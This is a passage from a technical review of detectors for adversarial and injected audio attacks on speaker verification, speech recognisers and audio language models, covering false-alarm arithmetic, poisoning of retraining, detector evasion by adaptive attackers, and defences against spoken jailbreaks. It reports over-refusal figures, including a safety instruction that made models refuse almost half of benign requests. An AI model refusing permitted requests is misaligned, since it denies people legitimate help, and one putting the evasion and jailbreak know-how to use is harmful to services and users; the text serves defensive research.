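The guarantee doesn't cover misses. A detector calibrated this way that scores recordings at random has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 99%.

### When attacks are rare

NormDetect, Li and colleagues' detector of inaudible commands, had an equal error rate (EER) of 2.23%, the point at which it flags the same share of benign clips as it misses of attacks. Suppose a voice service ran a detector at that point and received a million benign clips and 100 attacks a day. The detector would raise 22,300 false alarms and catch about 98 attacks, so only 0.4% of its alarms would be real. A real service may see many more attacks or none, which would change that percentage.

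For b benign recordings and a attacks, with a false-alarm rate f and a miss rate m, the share of alarms that are real is

a(1 − m) / (a(1 − m) + bf)

A perfect miss rate would hardly help here. With all 100 attacks caught, the share would still be 0.4%, because the false alarms dominate the sum. Lowering the false-alarm rate has a much larger effect:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
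|---|---|---|
| 2.23% | 22,300 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

The table keeps the miss rate at 2.23% in every row. This is optimistic, because the defender would have to raise the threshold to reach the lower rows and would then miss more attacks.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) calculated what share of a detector's alarms would be real on a computer network. He assumed a small installation that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If the detector caught all 20 and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught 70% of them at the same false-alarm rate, 58% would be real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusive record.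 Axelsson believed that a security officer would then learn to ignore the alarms, but he did not test this.

How much false alarms matter depends on how flagged clips are handled. If bank employees spent two minutes on each of the 22,300 clips flagged per day, they would need 743 hours a day. Asking the user to repeat the command or type a code takes far less time, so an automated service can tolerate a higher false-alarm rate than a team of human reviewers.

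### CODA-OCC and two kinds of benign speech

The detector that flagged most of the harmless YouTube recordings came from a study by Wang and colleagues. In that study, they also built AdvSV 2.0, a large collection of attacks on speaker verification, and CODA-OCC, a detector meant to handle different kinds of benign audio.

For AdvSV 2.0, the researchers made eight digital attacks for each of 5,669 speakers. They played attacks through three loudspeakers, priced from about $50 to $300, and recorded them on three phones in a soundproof studio, with the phone 0.3 metres from the loudspeaker. For some attacks, they first used a neural network that imitates playback, so that the perturbation would be more likely to survive real playback. This raised the average success rate against RawNet from 33.5% to 66.9%.

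The starting point for CODA-OCC was a hypersphere around features from wav2vec 2.0, the pretrained speech model. Its published objective is to minimise

R² + (1/n) Σ max(0, ‖f(x_i) − c‖² − R²)

where f(x_i) holds the features of benign recording i, and c and R are the centre and radius. This resembles the radius version of Deep SVDD with ν set to 1, and that setting makes the radius useless as a threshold. Suppose three benign recordings have squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the centre. The loss is 3 if R² is 3, 2.33 if R² is 2, and 2 if R² is 1 or 0. Training therefore has no reason to keep any recording inside the sphere. The paper's rule is to flag everything farther away than R, which would flag at least two of these three benign recordings. The reported results don't depend on that rule, because the researchers took their threshold from validation data instead.

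The contrastive part of CODA-OCC gives each of several wav2vec 2.0 layers its own hypersphere. Training pulls a layer's features towards that layer's centre and towards a shared benign centre, and pushes the centres of different layers apart. This is meant to keep details that the network would tend to discard if it were trained with a single small sphere. The paper describes this part in words and a diagram but gives no formula, so another team would have to guess how to weight the pull towards the shared centre against the push between layers.

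Domain alignment addresses differences between collections of benign speech. The researchers used two: Libri-Light, which consists of audiobooks, and VoxCeleb2, which comes from YouTube. Each collection gets a hypersphere with the objective above, and training adds two terms:

‖c_S − c_T‖² + MMD(S, T)

The first term is the squared distance between the centres of the two spheres. The second, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much the two sets of features differ as a whole. Its square is commonly calculated as the average similarity between pairs within S, plus the average within T, minus twice the average between S and T. If these averages are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the result is 0.9. If alignment raises the average between S and T to 0.7, the result falls to 0.1. The two terms measure different things, because a tight cluster and a wide ring can share a centre while their features are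 distributed differently.

For the detectors trained on both collections, the researchers added 120,146 VoxCeleb2 utterances from 459 speakers to the audiobook training set. The test set had about 62,000 benign utterances from each collection and 547,264 attacks. No speaker appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

| Detector | Benign training data | EER | False alarms, Libri-Light | False alarms, VoxCeleb2 | Miss rate |
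|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hypersphere | Libri-Light | 37.4% | 8.0% | 65.7% | 38.1% |
| Plain hypersphere | Both | 30.7% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Contrastive | Libri-Light | 18.1% | 2.9% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| Aligned | Both | 13.5% | 5.0% | 20.9% | 14.0% |
| CODA-OCC (contrastive and aligned) | Both | 11.2% | 2.6% | 19.9% | 11.2% |

A defender who had tested the plain hypersphere only on audiobooks would have badly underestimated its false-alarm rate on YouTube speech.

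Contrastive training roughly halved both the false alarms on VoxCeleb2 and the misses, although the detector had still learned only from audiobooks. This is the study's best evidence that a detector can generalise to unfamiliar benign speech. The effect of alignment is also fairly clear, because the plain hypersphere had an EER of 30.7% when trained on the same two collections, compared with 13.5% after alignment. Removing the term for the centres raised the aligned detector's EER to 16.7%, and removing the discrepancy term raised it to 18.9%. The study reports one result per setting, so the smaller differences may partly reflect chance in training.

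The aligned detectors were trained on VoxCeleb2 and tested on other speakers from the same collection. The result therefore shows that they adapted to a second kind of speech included in their training, but not how they would respond to a third kind left out of it, such as telephone calls.

The EER of 11.2% also combines very different false-alarm rates for the two collections. CODA-OCC flagged 2.6% of audiobook clips but almost one in five YouTube clips, and the overall rate is close to 11% only because the test contained about equal numbers of each. If 90% of a service's benign audio resembled VoxCeleb2, the same threshold would give a false-alarm rate of 18.2%.

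### Detecting the loudspeaker instead of the attack

About 93% of the recordings in AdvSV 2.0 had passed through a loudspeaker and a phone. Wang and colleagues describe this step only for attacks, and the benign test clips appear to come straight from the two speech collections. A detector could therefore do well in this test by recognising playback rather than the perturbation.

An earlier experiment, published by much of the same team, shows how serious the problem can be. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AdvSV*, trained a one-class detector on benign VoxCeleb2 speech. Its input was the difference between each recording and a vocoder's copy, much as in the study by Shi and colleagues. The researchers then varied which recordings had passed through a loudspeaker:

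| Benign recordings | Recordings to detect | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Replayed speech with no perturbation | 6.66% |
| Direct | Replayed attacks | 3.20–3.49% |
| Direct | Digital attacks | 66.73–69.83% |
| Replayed | Replayed attacks | 33.53–34.61% |

The ranges cover attacks made with one verifier and with several. When only the attacks had passed through a loudspeaker, the detector seemed to detect them very well, but it detected replayed speech that contained no attack almost as well. When the benign speech had also passed through a loudspeaker, the EER rose about tenfold. On digital attacks the EER was above 50%, which means the detector tended to rate attacks as more benign than benign speech. Wang and colleagues concluded that perturbations are harder to detect than playback.

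The equipment still had a large effect on the EER after both kinds of recording had gone through it. For attacks on a single verifier, the EER was 2.27% with the mid-priced loudspeaker and the more expensive Android phone, but 47.67% with the cheapest loudspeaker and the cheaper Android phone.

CODA-OCC uses different features, so it may detect perturbations better than this earlier detector. Its published miss rate doesn't show whether it does, because digital attacks made up at most 45,352 of the 547,264 attacks in its test, or 8.3%. CODA-OCC could have missed all of them and still had a miss rate of 11.2%. Separate results for digital attacks, and a test with replayed benign speech, would show how much it depends on the loudspeaker.

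A playback detector is still useful to a bank, which has good reason to reject a recording of a customer's voice. It would be a poor choice for a home assistant that must also accept commands from a disabled user's speech device.

### Attack examples hidden in model selection

Wang and colleagues trained CODA-OCC on benign audio alone, but they kept the version with the lowest EER on validation data, and computing an EER requires attacks. The paper lists only benign speech as validation data, so it is unclear which attacks they used. They may have used some of the 82,471 recordings in AdvSV 2.0 that are not in the test set.

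Choosing between versions of a model uses far less information from attacks than training on them does, but it can still have a large effect on detection performance. In the study of activations inside speech recognisers, the best of four layers had an AUC of 0.982 on audiobook speech, while choosing a layer at random would give an expected AUC of 0.53.

Wang and colleagues set their thresholds at the validation equal error rate (EER), where the false-alarm rate equals the miss rate, rather than choosing a false-alarm rate in advance. A defender with only benign audio would have to fix the false-alarm rate first, perhaps at 1%. Wang and colleagues don't report how many attacks CODA-OCC would miss at such a setting.

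A defender can avoid this dependence by fixing the number of training passes in advance, or by stopping when the loss on held-out benign recordings no longer falls. Neither rule ensures good detection, since a collapsed network would also have a very low loss. Testing these rules alongside selection by EER would at least show how much of a detector's accuracy came from having attack examples.

### How a shift raises a VAE's score

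Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, studied detectors of network intrusions and suspicious log entries. They argue that a detector trained only on normal data is immune to changes in attacks but is affected more severely when normal data changes. The claim of immunity is too strong, because a new attack can resemble normal data. The concern about changes in normal data applies directly to a VAE that compares its reconstruction error with a fixed threshold.

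In an invented example, a VAE processes spectrograms of 25,700 numbers, and its squared error on benign speech averages 0.04 per number, or 1,028 in total. If the totals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100, a threshold of 1,261 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. Users then buy a new phone whose microphone raises every number by 0.1, and the decoder, which wasn't trained on recordings from this microphone, doesn't reproduce the change. This adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the average squared error per number and 257 to the average total. The new average total of 1,285 is above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate rises to about 60%. A small change spread over the whole recording can therefore matter more than a large error in one place.

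Reconstruction probability can make the problem worse. In the earlier two-bin example, the decoder's standard deviation was 2 in a bin full of speech and 0.2 in a normally quiet bin. If a new microphone's hiss adds an error of 0.4 where there was none before, the score rises by 0.4²/(2 × 2²) = 0.02 in the speech bin and by 0.4²/(2 × 0.2²) = 2 in the quiet bin. The weighting that makes a faint whistle easier to detect also makes harmless hiss more likely to trigger a false alarm.

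A shift can also lower the scores. A codec that removes high frequencies leaves less detail to reconstruct, so the error on benign speech may fall. The defender would see fewer false alarms, but attacks might also stay below the old threshold. Han and colleagues warn that a change in normal data can cause both false alarms and misses.

*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which sets its threshold at an upper quantile of normal scores, notes that scores exceed the threshold more often as normal behaviour changes. A detector calibrated to a 1% false-alarm rate should flag about ten of every 1,000 benign recordings, so 40 alarms would be a clear sign that something had changed. The count alone doesn't show whether the cause is a software update or a series of attacks.

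### Training on varied benign audio

Training on more kinds of benign audio helped, but much less than combining that variety with alignment. Adding VoxCeleb2 to the training data lowered the plain hypersphere's equal error rate (EER) from 37.4% to 30.7%.

Engineers who listen for faults in machines have worked on the same problem. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2021 Challenge Task 2* (Kawaguchi, Imoto and colleagues, 2021) describes a challenge in which detectors trained only on normal machine sounds had to find faults under changed conditions. The five best teams used two approaches. One combined models of normal sound with outlier exposure, and the other modelled normal sound with features from a network trained to identify machines. After the next year's challenge, *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2022 Challenge Task 2* (2022) named two approaches that could help, one based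 on mixing data from different conditions and the other on classifying the conditions. Success with machines is only partial evidence about attacks, because machine faults are not designed to avoid detection.

Collecting varied recordings can be difficult. *Learning to Adapt to Domain Shifts with Few-shot Samples* (2022) used data in which each set of machine sounds had 1,000 normal clips from the original conditions and only three from the new ones. Three clips may be enough to adjust a model, but conformal calibration on them can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 25%.

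Augmentation adds variety by altering the recordings a defender already has, for example with echo, noise or a codec. The alterations have to match the changes that will occur in use. In the comparison on replayed speech, boosting high frequencies in the training data slightly lowered the VAE's EER, but changing the speed of the speech raised it. Augmentation can also teach a detector to accept attacks. If the defender adds faint noise to benign speech, some training examples will resemble speech with an adversarial perturbation. Playing the benign speech through loudspeakers should reduce false alarms on other speech from loudspeakers, but it also removes the cue that made detection look easy in the 2023 experiment.

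Choosing features that change little between devices may work better than trying to include every device in training. In Liu and colleagues' MicGuard tests, entropy maps caused far fewer false alarms on unfamiliar devices than ordinary spectrograms did. Entropy maps work less well in loud background noise, because the noise is also disordered. With white noise at 70 decibels, the average AUC was 0.968, and the researchers attribute the drop to false alarms on noisy benign speech.

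### Separate thresholds for separate devices

A single threshold can have an acceptable false-alarm rate overall but a very high one on some devices. Suppose benign scores average 10 on one phone and 14 on another, with a standard deviation of 2 on both, and that 90% of recordings come from the first phone. A threshold of 16.6 gives a false-alarm rate of 1% overall, but 0.05% on the first phone and nearly 10% on the second.

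Calibrating each phone separately gives thresholds of about 14.7 and 18.7, with a false-alarm rate of 1% on both. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026) applies this method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, to particle physics. It calibrates each of five energy ranges separately, which keeps the false-alarm probability at or below α in every range. *Device Specific Anomaly Detection Models for IoT Systems* cites a related argument that using one model for all devices' network traffic can cause many false alarms.

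Separate thresholds don't make the detector any better at distinguishing attacks. On the second phone, it now flags only audio that scores above 18.7 instead of 16.6, so it will miss more attacks. The defender also needs at least 99 benign recordings from each device for a false alarm rate of 1%. A household that gives 20 commands a day would produce that many in five days. The detector must also identify the device reliably. If the caller's own software reports which phone it is running on, an attacker can claim to have the one with the highest threshold.

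### Retraining and poisoning

Retraining on recent audio can follow changes that nobody predicted, but the recent audio may contain attacks. Han and colleagues point out that an anomaly detector can't distinguish a harmless change in normal data from a real anomaly, so somebody has to label the new examples. Their system, OWAD, reduces this work in four steps:

1. Convert the detector's outputs into calibrated measures of confidence.
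2. Use a statistical test to check whether their distribution has changed.
3. Select the few new examples that best explain the change, and ask a person to remove any attacks among them.
4. Update the model, with a penalty for altering the parameters that matter most for the old normal data.

The third step is harder with audio than with log entries. An analyst can't hear a well-made perturbation, so they can't confirm that a recording is benign by listening to it. The defender would have to rely on where the recording came from, for example by asking known users to read sentences on the new device.

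If the defender instead retrains on everything the detector accepts, an attacker can gradually move the boundary, which is called poisoning. Suppose benign recordings lie at 0 on some feature, and the detector accepts anything within 3 units of its centre. The defender repeatedly resets the centre to the average of the accepted recordings, while the attacker submits recordings just inside the far edge. If the attacker supplies 10% of the accepted recordings, the centre settles at 0.33, which does little harm. If the attacker supplies half, the centre moves towards 3, and the detector comes to accept recordings almost 6 units from benign speech. A large service receives so much benign audio that an attacker would struggle to supply half of the accepted recordings. A detector retrained separately for each household is much more exposed, because 20 injected commands a day would equal the number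 the family gives.

Recalibrating the threshold carries a similar risk even if the model stays fixed. With 999 calibration recordings and α at 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If 20 of those recordings are unnoticed attacks that score higher than all the benign ones, the threshold falls in the middle of the attack scores. The detector would miss about half of all similar attacks, although attacks make up only 2% of the calibration set.

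## Attacks that score as benign

Poisoning helps an attacker by moving the boundary or the threshold. An attack can also pass a well-calibrated detector simply because its own score is low. The perturbation may be too faint to change the score much, the attacker may have shaped the recording to pass, or the sound may be ordinary and only the words harmful. (A decoder that copies unfamiliar sounds well can also cause misses, even when the attack is loud.)

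### Perturbations smaller than the usual error

The perturbations that Wang and colleagues made never changed a sample of the waveform by more than 0.01, so their mean square was at most 0.01² = 0.0001. Suppose a VAE rebuilds waveforms with a mean squared error that averages 0.001 on benign recordings and has a standard deviation of 0.0003. Both figures are assumptions, and so is a normal distribution of errors. Suppose also that the decoder leaves the perturbation out of its copy, so that the perturbation adds its full energy to the error. Attacks then average 0.0011, and the AUC is

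Φ(0.0001 / (0.0003 × √2)) = Φ(0.236) ≈ 0.59

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The √2 is there because the AUC compares two random recordings, and both errors vary. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, this detector would catch 2.3% of the attacks. A decoder that copied part of the perturbation would do worse still.

The formula uses only the spread of the benign error, not its average. To reach an AUC of 0.95, the standard deviation would have to fall to about 0.000043, a seventh of the assumed value. A defender can measure the spread on benign recordings and estimate in advance whether reconstruction error could detect a perturbation of a given size.

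The score of a one-class CNN isn't tied to total energy in this way. Suppose the perturbation spreads its energy evenly between 0 and 8 kHz, so the top 1 kHz receives 0.0000125. If benign speech has an average power of 0.000002 in that band, with a standard deviation of 0.000001, the perturbation raises the band's power by 12.5 standard deviations. It raises the total reconstruction error by only a third of a standard deviation. A network that kept the band's energy as a feature would detect the attack easily, but training on benign speech doesn't specifically reward keeping that feature. A VAE can use the same evidence if its score is the reconstruction probability, which gives more weight to errors in quiet bands.

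Plain reconstruction error is therefore the score most vulnerable to faint perturbations. *Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from image recognition. MagNet, an earlier detector based on an autoencoder's reconstruction error, caught every attack of one type at one strength, but only 3% when the attacker halved the strength.

### Comparing outputs before and after reconstruction

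Liu, Zhao and colleagues built a detector called AEAE that also uses the protected classifier's response to the copy:

1. Train a small autoencoder on benign pictures.
2. Rebuild the new picture and measure the reconstruction error.
3. Give the classifier both the original and the copy, and measure how much its output changes. For CIFAR-10 the measure is the KL divergence between the two sets of class probabilities. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs with 1,000 classes, it is 1 if the predicted label changes and 0 if it doesn't.
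4. Pass the two numbers to an isolation forest, fitted to the same two numbers for 400 benign pictures.

The idea turns the decoder's weakness into an advantage. A copy that loses the perturbation adds little to the reconstruction error, but the classifier should then return to its original answer. A speaker verifier might give a stranger's recording a similarity of 0.30, the attacked version 0.80, and the rebuilt version 0.35. The change of 0.45 would stand out if a real customer's similarity only fell from 0.85 to 0.80. (These similarities are invented.)

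AEAE's results on CIFAR-10 show why it needs both numbers. The average benign error was 0.00051, and the sizes of the perturbations follow from the distances that the paper reports:

| Attack | Mean square of the perturbation | Compared with benign error | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, weakest setting | 0.0047 | 9 times as large | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner, one setting | 0.000008 | 1/64 as large | 84% |

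Reconstruction error separated the first attack from benign images, but the change in output did not, presumably because much of the large perturbation survived in the reconstruction. Only the change in output separated the second attack from benign images.

The drawback was a false-alarm rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10. The rate appears to have been much higher on ImageNet, where the average benign error was 0.00128. The researchers report precision, the share of flagged pictures that were attacks, for tests with 50 benign pictures each. If each test also had 50 attacks, most of the reported precisions imply 14 or 23 false alarms, a rate of 28% or 46%. Evidently, rebuilding a detailed photograph can change its label even without an attack. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

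Audio researchers have used the same comparison in speaker verification. *NCCR* (2025) describes an earlier detector that uses a vocoder to resynthesise the recording from features such as a mel spectrogram, then compares the verifier's scores for the two versions. Another detector, which Wang and colleagues call the state of the art, replaces the vocoder with a module that removes perturbations. A VAE could also produce the second version, but a one-class CNN can't because it has no decoder.

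### Attackers who know about the detector

Deep SVDD's distance and a VAE's reconstruction error are differentiable functions of the input, so anyone with a copy of the detector can calculate how a small change to the recording would raise or lower the score, just as attackers do with the output of a speech recogniser. An adaptive attacker uses these calculations to look for a recording that both fools the protected system and scores as benign.

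Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors of adversarial images against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Every detector failed against an attacker who knew everything about it. On CIFAR-10, the successful attacks looked the same as the original pictures. Six of the detectors were much less effective than their developers believed, even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Keeping a detector's weights secret gave little protection, because attacks made against a similar detector often worked against the real one.

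The ten detectors included neither a one-class CNN nor a VAE, but some were closely related to them. Three used principal component analysis, the linear counterpart of an autoencoder. Another estimated how densely the features of normal pictures surround a new picture's features, and flagged pictures in sparse regions. On CIFAR-10, it gave the adversarial picture a higher density than the original 80% of the time, even though the attacker had not tried to fool it. Detectors that relied on a second neural network did worst, which is a bad sign for one-class CNNs and VAEs.

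Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why strong claims about detection deserve suspicion. He treats the detector and the classifier it protects as one system. The system is robust at distance ε if it classifies the original input correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. He proves that if such a system exists, so does a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 without rejecting any inputs.

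In the proof, the new classifier takes an altered input, searches within ε/2 of it for an input that the old system accepts, and outputs that input's label. The search always succeeds because the original input lies within ε/2 and the old system accepts it. The input found is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the old system accepts only inputs that it classifies correctly, so the label is correct.

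This search could take impossibly long, so nobody would use the new classifier, but it gives a way to check published claims. Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 5% against every possible perturbation up to 0.01, and protects a verifier that is wrong about 2% of ordinary recordings. The combined system is right at least 88% of the time, so the detector's developers have implicitly claimed that a verifier exists that is right at least 88% of the time under any perturbation up to 0.005. If the best verifiers fall far short of that, the detector's reported error rates are probably too low.

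Tramèr applied the check to 14 published image detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. For one detector, the implied accuracy was 75% at a distance where the best classifier reached 30%. He attributes this mainly to a lack of adaptive tests. Most developers had shown that they could detect certain fixed attacks and concluded that they could detect all attacks.

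The theorem still allows a detector to be robust at up to twice the distance of a comparable classifier, which is a real gain. It covers only small changes to an original input, as measured by a distance. An injected command doesn't start from a benign recording of nearly the same sound, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to MicGuard or NormDetect.

### A hybrid of Deep SVDD and a VAE

Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji (2026), in *Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification*, combined the two methods and gave attackers knowledge of the result. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 with an extra Deep SVDD term that pulls the latent code of each picture towards a fixed centre for its class. The anomaly score is

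s(x) = min_k ‖z − c_k‖² + 0.1 ‖x − x̂‖²

where z is the latent code, c_k is the centre for class k, and x̂ is the copy. The first term is the squared distance to the nearest centre, and the second is the reconstruction error. The classifier then receives the copy instead of the original, in the hope that the VAE has removed the perturbation.

The defence succeeds if the detector flags an attack or the classifier still labels the copy correctly. At a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 9.19%, the results were:

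| What the attack takes into account | Flagged | Accepted and labelled correctly | Defence success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 11.08% | 68.26% | 79.34% |
| Classifier and VAE copy | 30.10% | 0.18% | 30.28% |
| Classifier, VAE copy and anomaly score | 16.02% | 38.35% | 54.37% |

In the first row, the detector flagged attacks hardly more often than benign pictures. Nearly all the protection came from the copying, so a hypersphere in the latent space doesn't automatically solve the problem of faint perturbations. In the second row, detection provided nearly all the protection and copying almost none. With a stricter threshold that lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.97%, the success rate in this row fell to 20.13%.

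In the third row, an attacker who also tried to lower the anomaly score unexpectedly did worse. Matsumura and colleagues conclude that evading the detector forces the attacker to weaken the part of the perturbation that causes the wrong label. That is plausible, but an attacker can ignore the anomaly score, so the defence can claim a success rate of at most 30.28%. A stronger attack that used the score might lower that rate further. Carlini and Wagner warn that testing a detector with the most obvious attack often makes it look much more robust than it is.

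A version with a contractive autoencoder, which uses no random sampling, succeeded 11.86% of the time in the second test. Matsumura and colleagues credit the VAE's advantage to its random latent samples, which make it harder for the attacker to calculate useful changes. The two autoencoders also had different training penalties, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of randomness. A VAE with a memory module did better than the hybrid, at 37.66%. The paper doesn't test the Deep SVDD distance and the reconstruction error separately, so its results don't show which an adaptive attacker defeats more easily. Its discussion section gives the hybrid's success rate as 25.59% instead of 30.28%, without explaining the difference.

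The arithmetic above slightly favours the one-class CNN, though a broader conclusion would need a direct test. An attacker who keeps the perturbation too faint to hear may evade plain reconstruction error without trying to. Evading a one-class CNN could take extra effort, though Carlini and Wagner's results suggest that the effort would usually succeed.

### Making evasion harder

Randomness was the most effective obstacle to attacks in Carlini and Wagner's study. One detector ran the classifier 30 times, switching off a different random set of units each time, and flagged pictures whose predictions varied. Successful attacks on CIFAR-10 then needed about five times as much distortion. The distortion was still invisible, but the researchers considered randomness the most promising direction. Tramèr cautions that defences based on randomness are notoriously hard to evaluate, and leaves open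 whether a result like his applies to them. Sampling a VAE's latent variables also introduces randomness, but scoring from the latent mean removes it, and averaging over many samples reduces it.

A defender can also combine detectors so that evading one makes an attack easier for another to detect. For example, attacks on FraudWhistler succeeded more often with louder perturbations, which a VAE should detect more easily. The benefit may be small, however. Most of those attacks succeeded when the perturbation had about 1/32 of the speech's power. If the speech has a mean square of 0.01, that perturbation has a mean square of about 0.0003, and with the benign errors assumed earlier, the VAE's AUC would rise only from 0.59 to 0.77.

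Physical limits help the defender more against some attacks than others. The loudspeaker, room and microphone distort a perturbation played over the air, and the attacker can't control them exactly. This makes the attack less successful, although Wang and colleagues recovered part of the loss by imitating playback in advance. Attackers who inject commands have less freedom, because the microphone's own circuits create the disorder that MicGuard measures. A bank can add its own limits by locking an account after a few refusals and never revealing the anomaly score.

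No one appears to have published an adaptive test of a one-class CNN or a VAE on adversarial audio. The nearest recent result, from *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026), concerns a detector that inspects an audio language model's attention, the weights it gives to different parts of its input. An attacker who knew about the detector reduced the share of attacks caught to 69%, but the attack became somewhat less successful.

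### Harmful requests in ordinary speech

Neither method can detect a semantic attack on an audio language model when it is spoken in a normal voice. If the same speakers record harmful and harmless requests on the same phone, the AUC should be about 0.5, and improving the CNN's boundary or the autoencoder's decoder wouldn't change this.

Feng and colleagues tested two defences that do respond to content. They used 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, converted them all to speech with the same synthesiser, and played them to ten open-source models. VoiceShield is a classifier built on Whisper, a speech recogniser, and screens requests before the model answers. The other defence is a written instruction that tells the model to be careful. The first three columns give the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer:

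| Defence | Plain request | Request inside a story | Average of six tests | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 37.6% | 24.5% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 4.4% | 16.2% | 16.5% | 30.7% |
| Written instruction | 0.3% | 9.7% | 6.4% | 46.1% |

The written instruction worked best but made the models refuse almost half of the benign requests. VoiceShield only reduced the success rate from 45.8% to 44.1% against an attacker who repeated a request in many different voices and needed just one to succeed.

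In mid-2025, Wen and colleagues still listed the lack of defences aimed specifically at such attacks as an open problem. Several such defences have appeared since. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) divides them into filters that examine the input and methods that change how the model processes it internally.

*AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model that answers a harmful request has failed to recognise the harm. A simple linear classifier was trained on the model's internal activations at each layer to separate harmful requests that had produced unsafe answers from benign ones. The classifier did increasingly well in the middle and later layers, while the probability that the model would begin a refusal stayed near zero. The activations therefore contained the information needed to recognise the harm, but the model didn't use it to refuse.

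Their defence, AEGIS, adds two small components to the model. A gate reads the activations h at a middle layer and computes a risk score

g = σ(f(h))

where f is a small neural network and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. If g exceeds a threshold, adapters in the later layers push the model towards refusing, with a strength proportional to g. On one model, removing the gate and leaving the adapters on for every request increased refusals of benign requests by 21.9 percentage points, compared with 5.3 with the gate.

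Across six models and three collections of attacks, AEGIS reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4%, but refusals of benign requests rose by 6.3 points. The 0.4% comes from tests where training included other examples from the same collection. When the researchers left a collection out of training, the average was 2.6%, and the worst result was 13.2%, for Voxtral Small on one collection. The harmful and benign training requests also came from different sources, so the gate may have learned some differences in voice or sound quality as well as differences in meaning. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attacks designed to defeat AEGIS.

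AEGIS learns from labelled harmful and benign speech, so it isn't a one-class method. The closest examples of benign-only training come from models that accept pictures and text. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the internal activations that 414 benign inputs produced in one such model. Its AUC was 0.994, higher than much more elaborate detectors achieved. This suggests that a one-class boundary can separate harmful from benign content if its features describe meaning.

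The result depended on an easy test, because the benign inputs in training and testing came from the same collection. The same study examined *JailDAM* (2025), a detector that scores inputs by reconstruction error. It needs no attack examples, although its training uses descriptions of harmful concepts written by GPT-4o. Its average score was 0.099 for familiar benign inputs, 0.158 for malicious inputs, and 0.166 for benign inputs from an unfamiliar collection. On average, it rated unfamiliar benign inputs as slightly more suspicious than attacks, much as the audiobook detector did with YouTube speech.

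The study's solution is to score each request by its distance to the nearest group of benign examples minus its distance to the nearest group of malicious ones. Suppose an unfamiliar but harmless request is 9 units from the benign examples and 12 from the malicious ones, while an attack is 8 from the benign and 3 from the malicious. A one-class score uses only the distance to the benign examples, so it ranks the harmless request as more suspicious, 9 against 8. The new score correctly ranks the attack as more suspicious, 5 against −3.

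This requires malicious examples, but they are much easier to obtain for harmful requests than for other audio attacks. Researchers have already written large collections of such requests, which a speech synthesiser can read aloud.
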